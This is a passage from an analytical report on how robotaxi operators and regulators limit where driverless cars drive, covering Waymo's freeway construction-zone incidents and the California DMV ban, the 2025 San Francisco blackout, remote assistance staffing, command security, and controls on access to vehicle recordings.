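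A map that shows a closed road as open is much more dangerous than one that shows an open road as closed, because the car arrives at full speed with a plan to drive through instead of taking an unnecessary detour. An operator can reduce the dangerous errors, while accepting more detours, by requiring recent confirmation that a road is open. For example, a car might take a freeway ramp only if the road agency's data or another car has confirmed within the past 15 minutes that the lanes ahead are open. A busy fleet could often meet that condition during the day. In the small hours, when crews prefer to close lanes, few cars would be out to confirm that the lanes are open, so the ramps would mostly stay off limits.

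A limit also has to reach the car to take effect. A car that has lost its connection keeps planning with the old map, so map data needs an expiry time, after which the car heads for a safe place to stop. California requires a redundant communications network and continuous monitoring of the link, which makes a long loss of connection less likely.

### What the car detects for itself

When the map is out of date, the automated driving system (ADS) must detect that the car is leaving its operational design domain (ODD). It compares the car's position with the permitted area, estimates how far the sensors can see, and looks for cones, barriers and signs. It can then choose another route, slow down, request remote assistance or bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

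All of these reactions are harder on a freeway. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second. If it brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², the distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *v*²/2*a* = 31.3²/6 ≈ 163 metres

so it has to recognise a closed lane from at least that far away. Remote staff can't make up for late recognition. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, pointed to the delay in communication as a particular problem at 70 mph. An answer that takes ten seconds arrives after the car has travelled more than 300 metres. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous too.

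If the ADS doesn't recognise the hazard, none of these reactions begins. It may also recognise the hazard but respond badly, like the Waymo car in San Antonio that slowed down for the flood and then drove into it. An operator can search for this second kind of failure by listing every occasion when the ADS detected that conditions were outside its limits but kept driving. The list should include only occasions when the car was on its way to a safe stopping place.

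### Emergency geofencing

A *geofence* is a boundary on a map that software treats as a limit. Since 1 July 2026, California has let emergency officials draw one around a fire, a flood or a crime scene and send it to the operators of driverless cars. Within two minutes of receiving it, an operator must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The geofence lasts as long as the official specifies.

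The two-minute limit applies to instructing the cars, and there is no deadline for the last car to leave. At 25 mph, a car can travel 0.8 miles before it has to be told to turn round. A car that has already stopped across a blocked street may be unable to leave, as in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025. Someone also has to send the message first, and firefighters who have just reached a burning building have more urgent work than drawing a boundary for taxis.

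Preparation can reduce that delay. If a fire department sets up the connection in advance, dispatchers could send the boundary from the emergency call centre while the crew is still on its way. After an agency says it wants to send geofencing messages, each operator has 30 business days to give the agency the information it needs, so a department that waits until its first major incident to ask could have no working connection. In a city with several operators, the department may have to make several arrangements.

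An operator that ignores a geofence risks having its permit restricted or suspended. Investigators should compare when the message was sent, when each car received it and when each car left the area, because an operator could meet its two-minute deadline while its cars stay in the way for half an hour.

### Orders from the regulator

If a company's own limits fail, the DMV can impose an operational restriction under sections 228.22 to 228.26 of its rules. It can limit vehicles, roads, hours and weather conditions, or require a person on board. The procedure depends on how urgent the danger is.

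| | With notice | Immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible grounds | Misleading information, failure to answer the DMV, an unreasonable risk of injury | An imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information, an open recall of the ADS |
| Takes effect | 30 days after written notice | At once |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days | 5 days |
| Hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
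| While the company waits | The DMV must postpone the order if it has not decided in time | The order remains in force |

The DMV's director, or an officer chosen from the department's staff, conducts the hearing, so the company argues before the agency that issued the order. To have a restriction lifted without a hearing, a company can submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules don't say what evidence is enough.

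The DMV may immediately suspend cars with an open recall of their automated driving system, even if the recall concerns only one type of road. Waymo's whole fleet was under such a recall in November 2026, but the department let the cars keep driving on surface streets. The rule could still encourage companies to file recalls late, because a company that repairs its cars before filing is less likely to have them suspended.

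A regulator's order usually comes after the incidents that justify it, and it applies only within the state, even when the same software is driving cars in other states. But the DMV can choose a limit that is easy to check. A passer-by who sees an empty Waymo on a California freeway knows that something is wrong, but could not tell whether a car was obeying a limit on visibility.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

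Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first cases Waymo reported to NHTSA of its cars entering freeway construction zones were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp.

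The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had measures in place to improve its awareness of closures and response to them. Better closure information was a sensible response because road crews had planned the Phoenix closures in advance.

It did not prevent the next incursions. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the filing that NHTSA published, the ADS may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A system with the second fault might move away from a merging truck into a closed lane because it treats the cones as the lesser danger.

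In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade described a similar incursion during a ride from San Mateo to San Francisco that month. He said that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit, before it left the freeway. A frightened passenger can't judge speed precisely, but his account fits the filing's description of cars driving "at speed" through the zones.

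#### The first recall and the return

On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. NHTSA's acknowledgement dates the company's report 12 June. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation ADS that could drive on freeways without a driver.

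The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and make more remote assistance available in construction zones. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and updated the last car on 29 June.

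Outsiders had little chance to judge the remedy before the cars returned to freeways. The version of the filing NHTSA received on 17 June described it only as improvements in detecting and avoiding construction zones, along with extra operational protocols. The fuller description arrived on 2 July, a week after freeway service resumed. State officials may have known more, because Waymo said in *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* that it had notified both state and federal regulators.

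#### The autumn incursions

Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September. Its next recall, 26E086, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. The company reported no collisions or injuries. If the list is complete, the cars had driven on freeways for about fourteen weeks without a known incident of this kind, then had eleven in under six weeks. Engineers would want to know whether a software release, a new kind of closure or the expansion of the service explains the change.

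The published dates differ. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports a DMV spokesperson as saying that three cars entered a closure on 5 November, while the recall lists three incidents on 9 November. One of the dates may be wrong, or there may have been two such groups, with the 5 November group among the first eight incidents. Two groups would be worse for Waymo, because it would have had four days' warning before the second.

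On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a *traffic break*, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. This kind of closure moves, has no cones and may last only minutes, so no map could have shown it.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order applied to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. The department called the driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, stressed that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions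 and corrective actions.

The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also suspended freeway service in its other markets. Potter pointed out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California could not require this. On 19 November the company filed the new recall, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars and included the sixth-generation ADS as well as the fifth. The interim measure was to remove freeway driving altogether.

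When Hawkins told KJZZ that Waymo had already sent out software to address these problems, it had done so only for the separate recall for manual traffic control. According to Rivers, the remedy for closed lanes was still unfinished on 30 November. The California order was apparently still in force in early December.

The DMV was right to act before anyone was hurt, because road workers on foot have almost no protection from a car at freeway speed and Waymo's first remedy had already failed. A freeway ban does send trips onto surface streets, where human drivers have more fatal crashes per mile than on freeways, and the same may be true of driverless cars. The limit was still proportionate because it left in place a surface-street service that was providing over half a million trips a week across the country.

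### Why the limits failed together

Waymo had one limit based on the map and another based on the car's perception. Suppose the map misses 1 closure in 100 and the car fails to recognise 1 in 100. If the failures were independent, a car would enter only 1 closure in 10,000.

A closure being missing from the map and the car failing to recognise it are unlikely to be independent. The closures missing from the map tend to be those set up in a hurry, with few signs and badly spaced cones, which are also hard for the car to recognise. If the car misses one in five of the unmapped closures, it enters 1 in 500 of all closures, twenty times the first estimate. A traffic break is an extreme case, because the map never contains it and there are no cones to detect.

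The remedy of June 2026 improved both layers, but the protection still depended on a person or a system identifying each closure. A rule such as "avoid construction zones" can't contain a fault in recognising construction zones, because the car applies the rule only after it has recognised one. To contain this fault, a limit must work even when the car is wrong about what is in front of it. A ban on freeways does this, but it makes many trips slower.

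Less drastic limits are possible. The public accounts do not give the times of the incursions, but if most happened at night, Waymo could have kept its cars off freeways during the hours when crews usually close lanes. It could also close a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car detects a likely construction zone. A car that misses the cones at the entrance may still detect machinery and workers a few seconds later. That would be too late for the first car, but closing the stretch then might have kept out one or both of the others that entered the construction zone near Burlingame, depending on how closely they followed.

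The same reasoning should guide the decision to lift the DMV's order. According to CBS News, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. As with school buses, the company should count encounters rather than miles. An intervention by the specialist at the wheel should count as a failure if the car would otherwise have entered a closure. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 10,000 closures, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, which would take ten months at an assumed 100 encounters a day.

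The DMV could reasonably accept less evidence from road driving if Waymo added replays of all the known incursions and staged closures on a test track. It should also ask for separate results for unannounced and moving closures, because a good average over planned roadworks would be weak evidence about the cases the limits failed to catch before.

### Limits in the United Kingdom and Shenzhen

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more of these limits in the government's authorisation, which specifies the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also sets a general standard that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

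A separate permit for passenger services specifies the area where the service may run and lasts for at most five years, so the operator has to justify the service again even if nothing has gone wrong. If the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must also consent, a power San Francisco does not have over Waymo. In 2025 the British government planned to bring the full authorisation scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow passenger pilots before then, so there is little experience of how the scheme works when something fails.

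Under a regulation that the Chinese city of Shenzhen adopted in 2022, a fully automated car with no driver may travel only in areas and on road sections that the city's traffic police have designated. In California, the company proposes the roads and the state approves them. Shenzhen's traffic police also deal with crashes and closures every day, which could help them withdraw a dangerous road quickly. But cones can still appear overnight on a designated road, and the car then depends on map updates and its sensors, as it would in California.

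## Deciding what the vehicle may do alone and what remote staff may do

Even on roads where it is allowed to drive, a robotaxi meets situations that its automated driving system (ADS) can't resolve, such as a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. The operator has to settle in advance whether the car or remote staff will decide what the car does next. A car that decides everything alone may drive on after misreading the scene, but requesting help too often may leave it sitting in traffic waiting for an answer, as happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

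The table shows a division of authority that would fit California's rules.

| Who decides | Examples | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle alone | Steering, braking, giving way, choosing a gap in traffic, stopping in a minimal risk condition | It must stay within its operational design domain |
| The vehicle, after asking for advice | Whether a traffic signal is dead, whether a bus has its red lights on, how to get past a blocked lane | It rejects advice that conflicts with its safety rules |
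| A remote person | Ordering the car to stop and stay stopped, take another route or end the trip | The person must have training for that task, and only a remote driver may steer or brake |
| Police or firefighters at the scene | Stopping the car, having it moved, or moving it themselves | Remote staff must follow their instructions |

Any of these parties should be able to stop the car, but starting it again needs more care. For example, California forbids remote staff to move the car during a traffic stop unless an officer tells them to.

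### Remote assistance and remote driving

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or revised goals while the ADS keeps driving, and may also tell the ADS to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. A remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, for example by steering or braking.

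Suppose a delivery truck blocks a narrow street, and a remote employee draws a line on a screen to lead the car round it through the oncoming lane. The rules exclude choosing waypoints from the dynamic driving task but include planning manoeuvres, so drawing the line could count as either assistance or driving. If the employee marks two or three points, and the ADS works out the path and waits for a gap, this is assistance. If the employee traces the exact path and picks the moment to go, it looks like remote driving. A useful test is whether the employee has to watch for oncoming cyclists. An employee who must do so is driving, because watching the road in real time is part of the driving task.

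The classification matters because California requires much more of remote drivers. Operators of deployed fleets must meet the same requirements as companies that are still testing.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid driver's licence | Valid licence for at least three years, and a DMV permit |
| Driving record | No requirement | At most one violation point, no crash at fault that hurt or killed anyone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in ten years |
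| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each driving task |
| Fatigue | No specific requirement | The company must assess the risk and describe how it reduces it |

A company therefore has a reason to classify doubtful cases as assistance. The lighter requirements also rest on the assumption that advice is less dangerous than steering, which isn't always true. In Austin, a car passed the stopped school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Requiring a clean driving record probably wouldn't have prevented that, but testing whether the assistant could recognise a bus's signals on compressed video might have.

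### A request for help, step by step

The ADS sends a request to remote staff when it cannot choose between two interpretations of a scene with enough confidence. At a junction, it might estimate a 70% chance that the signal has lost power and a 30% chance that glare is hiding a red light. The operator sets the confidence the ADS needs to act alone, and should set it higher where a mistake could kill someone.

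The car then slows or stops. Asking early is better because the answer may arrive before the car reaches the junction. At 25 mph, a car covers about 110 metres in ten seconds. If it has to wait, it should do so where it blocks the fewest people, such as behind the stop line.

Next, the car sends its position, live video and a specific question to the operator's centre, where software assigns the request to an agent with the right certification. The agent needs the option to answer "I can't tell", because someone who can only answer "yes" or "no" has to guess when the picture is blurred.

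Finally, the ADS checks the answer. It should treat the answer as one more piece of evidence, and confirm that the path is clear and that the scene has not changed since the agent looked at it. An answer that lets the car move needs far more checking than one that makes it more cautious. For a stopped school bus, the operator could require a second agent to agree whenever the stop arm still appears to be out on the car's own cameras. Some cars would wait longer behind buses with their arms folded in, but that is better than passing a bus with its arm out.

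### When the connection is slow or lost

Delay is more dangerous in remote driving than in remote advice, because a remote driver who sees the road late also brakes late, while a car waiting for advice can stay where it is. California requires companies to state the average and maximum delay between the car and a remote assistant, and how they tested that the system can handle the delay. The maximum is more useful. If 99 messages take 0.1 seconds and one takes 5 seconds, the average is only 0.15 seconds, but a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres during the slow message.

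Each answer from remote staff needs an expiry time, because old advice can also be dangerous. If an agent confirms that a lane is free and the message arrives twenty seconds later, somebody may have stepped into that lane.

When the connection fails completely, the ADS can keep driving because it doesn't depend on the link for steering or braking, but the operator has to decide for how long. If every car stopped as soon as it lost its connection, one failed mobile mast could block a whole district. A sensible rule lets the car continue through a short gap and, after a longer one, makes it head for a place where it can park. A remotely driven car must brake by itself as soon as the commands stop arriving.

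Companies must also tell California what the car does when the link degrades. The redundant network the state requires may not help in a power cut, because both mobile networks may draw electricity from the same substation.

### On-board monitors

A separate monitor that checks the software's output while the car drives can catch some of the mistakes that the ADS makes with high confidence and never requests help with. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany that uses two such monitors.

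The Function Monitor compares the outputs of several perception models, such as one using camera images and one using lidar. It checks only objects inside a "safe zone" around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount on an object's type, distance or size, the monitor flags the mismatch, and the system excludes the inconsistent model when combining results.

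The Anomaly Monitor checks whether a scene resembles the data used to train the perception models. If the scene does not, the car should switch to a simpler program that uses no machine learning and detects objects from the shape of their lidar echoes. The car can then continue with restrictions or stop. Both monitors save a recording when they raise a flag. Problems that the car cannot resolve go to a control centre, where an operator can change the car's driving mode, stop it or drive it remotely.

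The researchers tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera model classified it as a truck, and the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the Function Monitor triggered an emergency stop. In the second test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception model with that recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no alert.

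These tests show that the monitors can work, but not how often they do. Aslam and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative and report no rate of missed hazards or false alarms. They tested each monitor separately and did not validate the switch to the simpler program. The first test used only two models, so there is no majority when they disagree, and the system can detect a problem but cannot determine which model to trust. The retrained model recognised a scene nearly identical to one it had been trained on, which is weak evidence that it would recognise other people lying in other roads.

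Whether a fleet could use such a monitor depends on the rate of false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 miles, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would make 2,000 unnecessary stops or requests for help each week. The operator would need staff to deal with them.

### How many remote staff a fleet needs

The average number of busy staff is the number of cars multiplied by the length of a request and divided by the time between requests. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help once every two hours and needs an agent for one minute:

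1,000 × 1/120 ≈ 8.3

About eight agents are busy on average, but requests arrive at random, so the operator needs spare capacity. A standard queueing formula shows that with nine agents on duty, about three-quarters of requests would wait, and the average delay would be over a minute. With twelve agents, fewer than one request in five would wait, and the average delay would be about three seconds.

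Now suppose that something makes every car ask once every ten minutes:

1,000 × 1/10 = 100

The twelve agents can still answer only twelve requests a minute. If each car they release drives for ten minutes before it needs help again, only about 120 cars are moving at any time. Nearly all of the other 880 are waiting, each for more than an hour. Over half the fleet is at a standstill within the first ten minutes.

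Hiring 100 people for a rare event would be expensive, and they would have little to do on other days. Reducing the number of requests to remote agents is usually better. If one supervisor can notify all the cars in a district that the signals are out, the agents don't have to confirm it for each car.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. By the next morning, PG&E had reconnected 110,000 customers and 21,000 were still without power (Fortune, 2025). The times in the table come from Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

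| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 pm | The first traffic signals are dark |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to bring cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for help rise far above the usual level |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in areas that still have no power |

Waymo's ADS treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding and waits for a reply. For the first five hours, this caused no notable trouble. Then requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood still at the junctions. The surge came at about sunset, when a junction without street lights is harder to interpret, though Waymo does not give this as a cause.

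Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The CPUC calls these "stoppage events", meaning stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The filing's figure is for stops, about two per car on average, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, both wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. At a minimum of two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours. The real total is probably much higher, but at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

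More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and emergency crews moved two. The DMV's new immobilization reports would leave out stops where the car drove on by itself, so the CPUC's measure gives a much better picture of such an event. Operators report that measure quarterly, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular figures and voluntarily released the figures given here.

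The delays also affected people dealing with the emergency. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. One passenger waited about three minutes for customer support, then gave up and got out.

#### Waymo's explanation and changes

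Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the problem to the scale of the outage and to a confirmation procedure dating from the company's early deployment. The procedure had worked in smaller outages, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That number does not show how many crossings went smoothly, because it could include a car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed safely.

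The scale of the outage does little to excuse Waymo. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center said the outage was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. Waymo knew that its cars sent confirmation requests at dark signals, and could have calculated what would happen if hundreds of them did so in the same hour. After the surge began, Waymo also took almost an hour to suspend the service.

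Waymo has since made two changes that address the cause. An alert now goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that the cars there ask for help less often. Marking a region is more valuable because it reduces the number of requests, while the alert only makes people react sooner. Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents and its training for hotline staff.

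Fewer questions also mean fewer human checks, and those checks have some value in a blackout. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive off against an officer's signal. In the crash of 8 May 2026, a Waymo car lost sight of an officer directing traffic, so the danger is real whether or not the blackout changes contributed to that crash. An operator could let the cars cross dark junctions alone but still require human confirmation wherever they detect an officer or emergency lights.

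A test would be better evidence than a description of the changes. Koopman proposed mock disaster drills at Waymo's test sites, with city officials present. Waymo could also send its remote staff an hour of simulated requests without warning, at the same rate as on 20 December, and measure how long the cars wait. An earthquake would be even harder to handle, because the mobile network might also fail and leave the cars without remote help.

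### Remote staff abroad

At the March hearing, San Francisco's supervisors also asked where the remote staff work. Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and some of the operators are in the Philippines. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on people there to assess an emergency in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that their location "had no implications" for the blackout, and that the company can add remote staff when demand rises.

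Jain is probably right about the blackout, where the problem was a shortage of answers. Distance adds little delay to remote advice. Manila is about 11,000 km from San Francisco, so a signal in an optical fibre takes at least 0.11 seconds to make the round trip, and somewhat longer on a real route. This delay hardly matters when a person takes several seconds to study a picture, but it would matter for remote driving, because a car at 25 mph moves more than a metre in 0.11 seconds.

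Unfamiliarity with local traffic law is a better reason for concern. A remote assistant who has never seen an American school bus in traffic needs more training to judge its signals. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin worked in Michigan, so hiring within the United States does not prevent such errors. California requires remote assistants to hold a valid driver's licence but does not specify which country must have issued it. Testing assistants on the questions they will have to answer would do more for safety than restricting where they work.

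The number of staff deserves more attention than their location. It is unclear whether all 70 are on duty at once. If 70 is the whole workforce and it works in shifts, perhaps 20 are available at any time. Even if all 70 had been working during the blackout and handling only San Francisco, the city's 829 cars could have overwhelmed them. If each car had sent one request every ten minutes and each request had taken one minute to handle, the requests would have kept 83 people busy.

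Waymo did not tell the supervisors how many people it had added for emergencies, and SFCTA says the company also withheld the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation. California sets no minimum ratio, but companies have to describe how they decide how many agents must be available, so the DMV can at least ask about a day like 20 December. For each major incident, a company should be able to state how many agents were on duty, how many requests arrived and how long the slowest 1% of requests waited.

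### Police and firefighters at the scene

Emergency crews often cannot wait for the operator. The day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Patrick Rabbitt, deputy chief of operations at the San Francisco Fire Department, told the supervisors that firefighters cannot always reach Waymo by phone and that remote staff sometimes cannot move the car.

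Complaints from the city's public safety officials had already led to AB 1777, the 2024 state law behind the 30-second limit for answering the emergency line. Operators must staff the line whenever their cars are on public roads, and the person who answers must have *situational awareness* of the car, meaning they know where it currently is and what is around it. A call centre that answers quickly but transfers the caller to another queue would not comply.

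The dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, 106 times the new limit. A company can meet the limit on ordinary days and still miss it in a disaster, when it matters most. The company should therefore staff the emergency line with people who do not also handle requests from passengers or cars.

Both kinds of remote staff must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. They must also follow first responders' instructions, either by having the car move as directed or by letting an official move it. Some cars have an *override system*, which lets police and firefighters stop or move the car themselves. California does not require one, but a company that installs one must make it usable in an emergency and train crews to use it.

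The company also has to publish a *first responder interaction plan*, which explains how to approach the car, tell whether the ADS is on, switch it off and confirm that it is off. The plan also covers how to disconnect the power, check whether anyone is inside, cut the body open safely and tow the car away. The instructions must allow crews to get the car out of the road with or without remote help. The company has to review the plan at least once a year and update it after incidents.

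Waymo said in December 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders. Training helps most when the phone line has failed, but it also passes work to public agencies. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, objected to her colleagues becoming "default roadside assistance". The override should be for cars that are blocking an emergency, and the operator should send its own staff to the others.

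### Protecting the authority to send commands

A system that lets remote staff stop or redirect a car could also let an intruder do so. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their cars meet current industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks, intrusions and "false vehicle control commands", but lets them choose the methods.

The first protection is *authentication*, proving who sent a command. Remote staff should log in with a physical security key as well as a password. The operator's server then digitally signs each command, and the car rejects any command whose signature is wrong. The signed message should name one car and include a serial number and an expiry time. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine "go ahead" and send it again at another junction.

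Separate roles limit the damage from a stolen account or a dishonest employee. A remote assistant needs access only to the assigned request, and only while it is open. Only people with a remote driver's permit should have access to the driving controls. Commands to many cars at once need the strictest limits, because a false order to stop could cause as much disruption in seconds as the blackout did in an hour. An operator could require two people to approve any order that affects more than, for example, twenty cars. The operator would also need a faster procedure for real emergencies, with a review afterwards.

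If the ADS checks each piece of advice against its own safety rules, an intruder who can send advice still cannot make the car drive into a pedestrian it has detected. Remote driving bypasses much of this protection, which is a good reason to leave it switched off in cars that don't need it.

The operator should record every command in a log that staff can add to but cannot alter. Each entry should show who sent the command, their role, the car, the time, the question the agent was answering, the pictures on the agent's screen and what the car did next. The car should keep its own record of the commands it receives, because a command missing from the centre's log may have come from an intruder. The log would also help investigators find wrong answers that caused no crash. Because it contains street images, the operator has to control access to it as with any other camera recording.

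Someone can issue a false command without hacking anything, for example by calling the emergency line, pretending to be a police officer and asking for a car to be moved. The rules also let officials send emergency geofences by "commonly available communication methods", which are convenient in a crisis but may be easy to imitate. Operators can register the numbers and accounts of police and fire departments in advance, and call back on a known number if an unusual request comes from an unregistered number or account. They should obey a doubtful request to stop one car while they check it, but they should verify a doubtful request to clear a whole district before acting on it.

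In 2023, activists immobilized driverless cars simply by placing traffic cones on their hoods, according to the California State Assembly. Signatures and passwords can't prevent a physical attack like this, so the car has to report what happened and a person has to come and remove the cone.

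## Restricting who may see the data the vehicles record

A robotaxi films its passengers and everyone it passes. Waymo's white Jaguars carry about 29 cameras inside and out, according to Popular Science's *Police can't find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo*. Passengers have accepted the company's terms, but pedestrians have not and may not know they were recorded.

### What the cars record and who wants it

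| Data | What it can reveal | Who may want it |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior video | Faces, number plates, who enters a clinic or a church | Engineers, model trainers, remote staff, insurers, police |
| Cabin video and sound | Who travelled together, what they did and said | Support staff, model trainers, police |
| Laser scans | Exact shapes of streets and buildings, movements of people | Engineers, mapmakers, foreign states |
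| Location | Homes, workplaces, daily routines | Engineers, insurers, advertisers, police, foreign states |
| Rider account | Name, phone number, payment details, past trips | Billing staff, advertisers, police |

Most of these people need only a small part of the data. An engineer studying a late stop doesn't need the passenger's name, and a billing clerk doesn't need video. The danger grows when someone can combine different kinds of data. A laser scan of a street is fairly harmless, but a year of one person's trips, with video of each arrival, reveals much about that person's life.

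### Designing the controls

The order of the controls matters because each one reduces what the next has to protect. The first and easiest is to collect less data. Cabin microphones should stay off until a passenger calls for help, because nobody can leak a conversation the car never recorded. A car waiting empty at a depot needs no cabin video.

The car can also process data on board and send only the result. To find lost property, software in the car could report "bag on the rear seat" without uploading a picture of the passenger who left it. But if the car then deletes the picture, nobody can check the result later.

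The operator should then separate identity from driving data. One database holds accounts and payments, and another holds recordings under random numbers. A third, run by a different team, holds the table that matches those numbers to accounts. Data protection lawyers call this *pseudonymisation*. The recordings remain personal data because somebody can still link them to an account.

Blurring faces and number plates protects people outside the car, but a detector that sounds accurate can still expose many of them. Suppose it misses a given face in 1% of frames. A 30-second clip at 10 frames a second has 300 frames, so if the misses are independent, the chance of hiding the face in all of them is

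0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The face would be visible in at least one frame 95% of the time. The figure is lower in practice because misses cluster in dark or awkward frames, and software can fill the gaps by tracking a person from frame to frame. The operator should still measure how many people remain recognisable per clip, not per frame.

Access to the remaining data, like the authority to send commands, should depend on a person's role and should expire. It should also require a stated purpose. Someone training a model may need thousands of clips for months, but not the locations where they were recorded.

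Whenever somebody opens, copies or exports a recording, the system should add an entry to the *access log* showing who accessed which data, when and for what stated purpose. As with the log of remote commands, staff must not be able to alter the access log.

Someone also has to read the log, and random checks catch little. Suppose an employee opens 200 recordings a month, two of them out of curiosity, and a reviewer checks ten at random. The chance that the ten include at least one of the two is

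1 − (190 × 189)/(200 × 199) ≈ 0.10

If the employee continues this for a year, the chance of detection reaches about 71%, but by then 24 people have lost some privacy. Reviewers are more likely to catch misuse if software first picks out suspicious entries, such as a recording with no open case, repeated searches for one number plate, or footage from the employee's own street.

The last control is deleting data on a schedule. Deletion has to include backups, contractors' copies and training sets, or copies will remain after the original is gone. A model already trained on the footage is harder to correct, since removing one person's influence may require retraining it.

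### One request for 40 recordings

Suppose an engineer needs 40 recordings to find out why some cars start moving before a school bus has folded in its stop arm.

The engineer files a request with the case number of the fault. Before anyone watches a recording, a search tool searches the labels that the automated driving system (ADS) attached to each scene, finds 300 encounters, and selects 20 in which the car moved early and 20 in which it waited, so that the engineer can compare them.

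The tool then trims each recording to the encounter and leaves out the cabin video and the rider's number. It also replaces the street address with the layout of the lanes, because a bus stop and a time of day can show where a particular child lives.

If the engineer replays a blurred scene through the driving software, the blurring may change what the software detects, and the failure may not recur. The replay should therefore run on a protected server that holds the original images, while the engineer sees the blurred video together with the ADS's detections and planned path. If a case depends on a detail that the blurring hides, such as which way a crossing guard was facing, the engineer can ask for the original clip.

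A data steward outside the engineering team checks that the request fits the case, then lets the engineer view the recordings for 14 days but not download them. A second person has to approve any unblurred clip. If the engineer opens a 41st recording or returns to one clip nine times, the log reviewer asks why. The engineer may have a good reason, since difficult clips deserve a second look.

The access ends after 14 days. The clips that show the fault go into the regression tests, where access remains restricted, and the others return to the ordinary deletion schedule.

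All this might take a day, which is too long if cars are passing buses at that moment. The operator needs an emergency route that grants access at once and triggers a review the next morning. If access is always slow, engineers also start keeping private copies, which defeats the purpose of restricting it.

### Why removing names does not make trips anonymous

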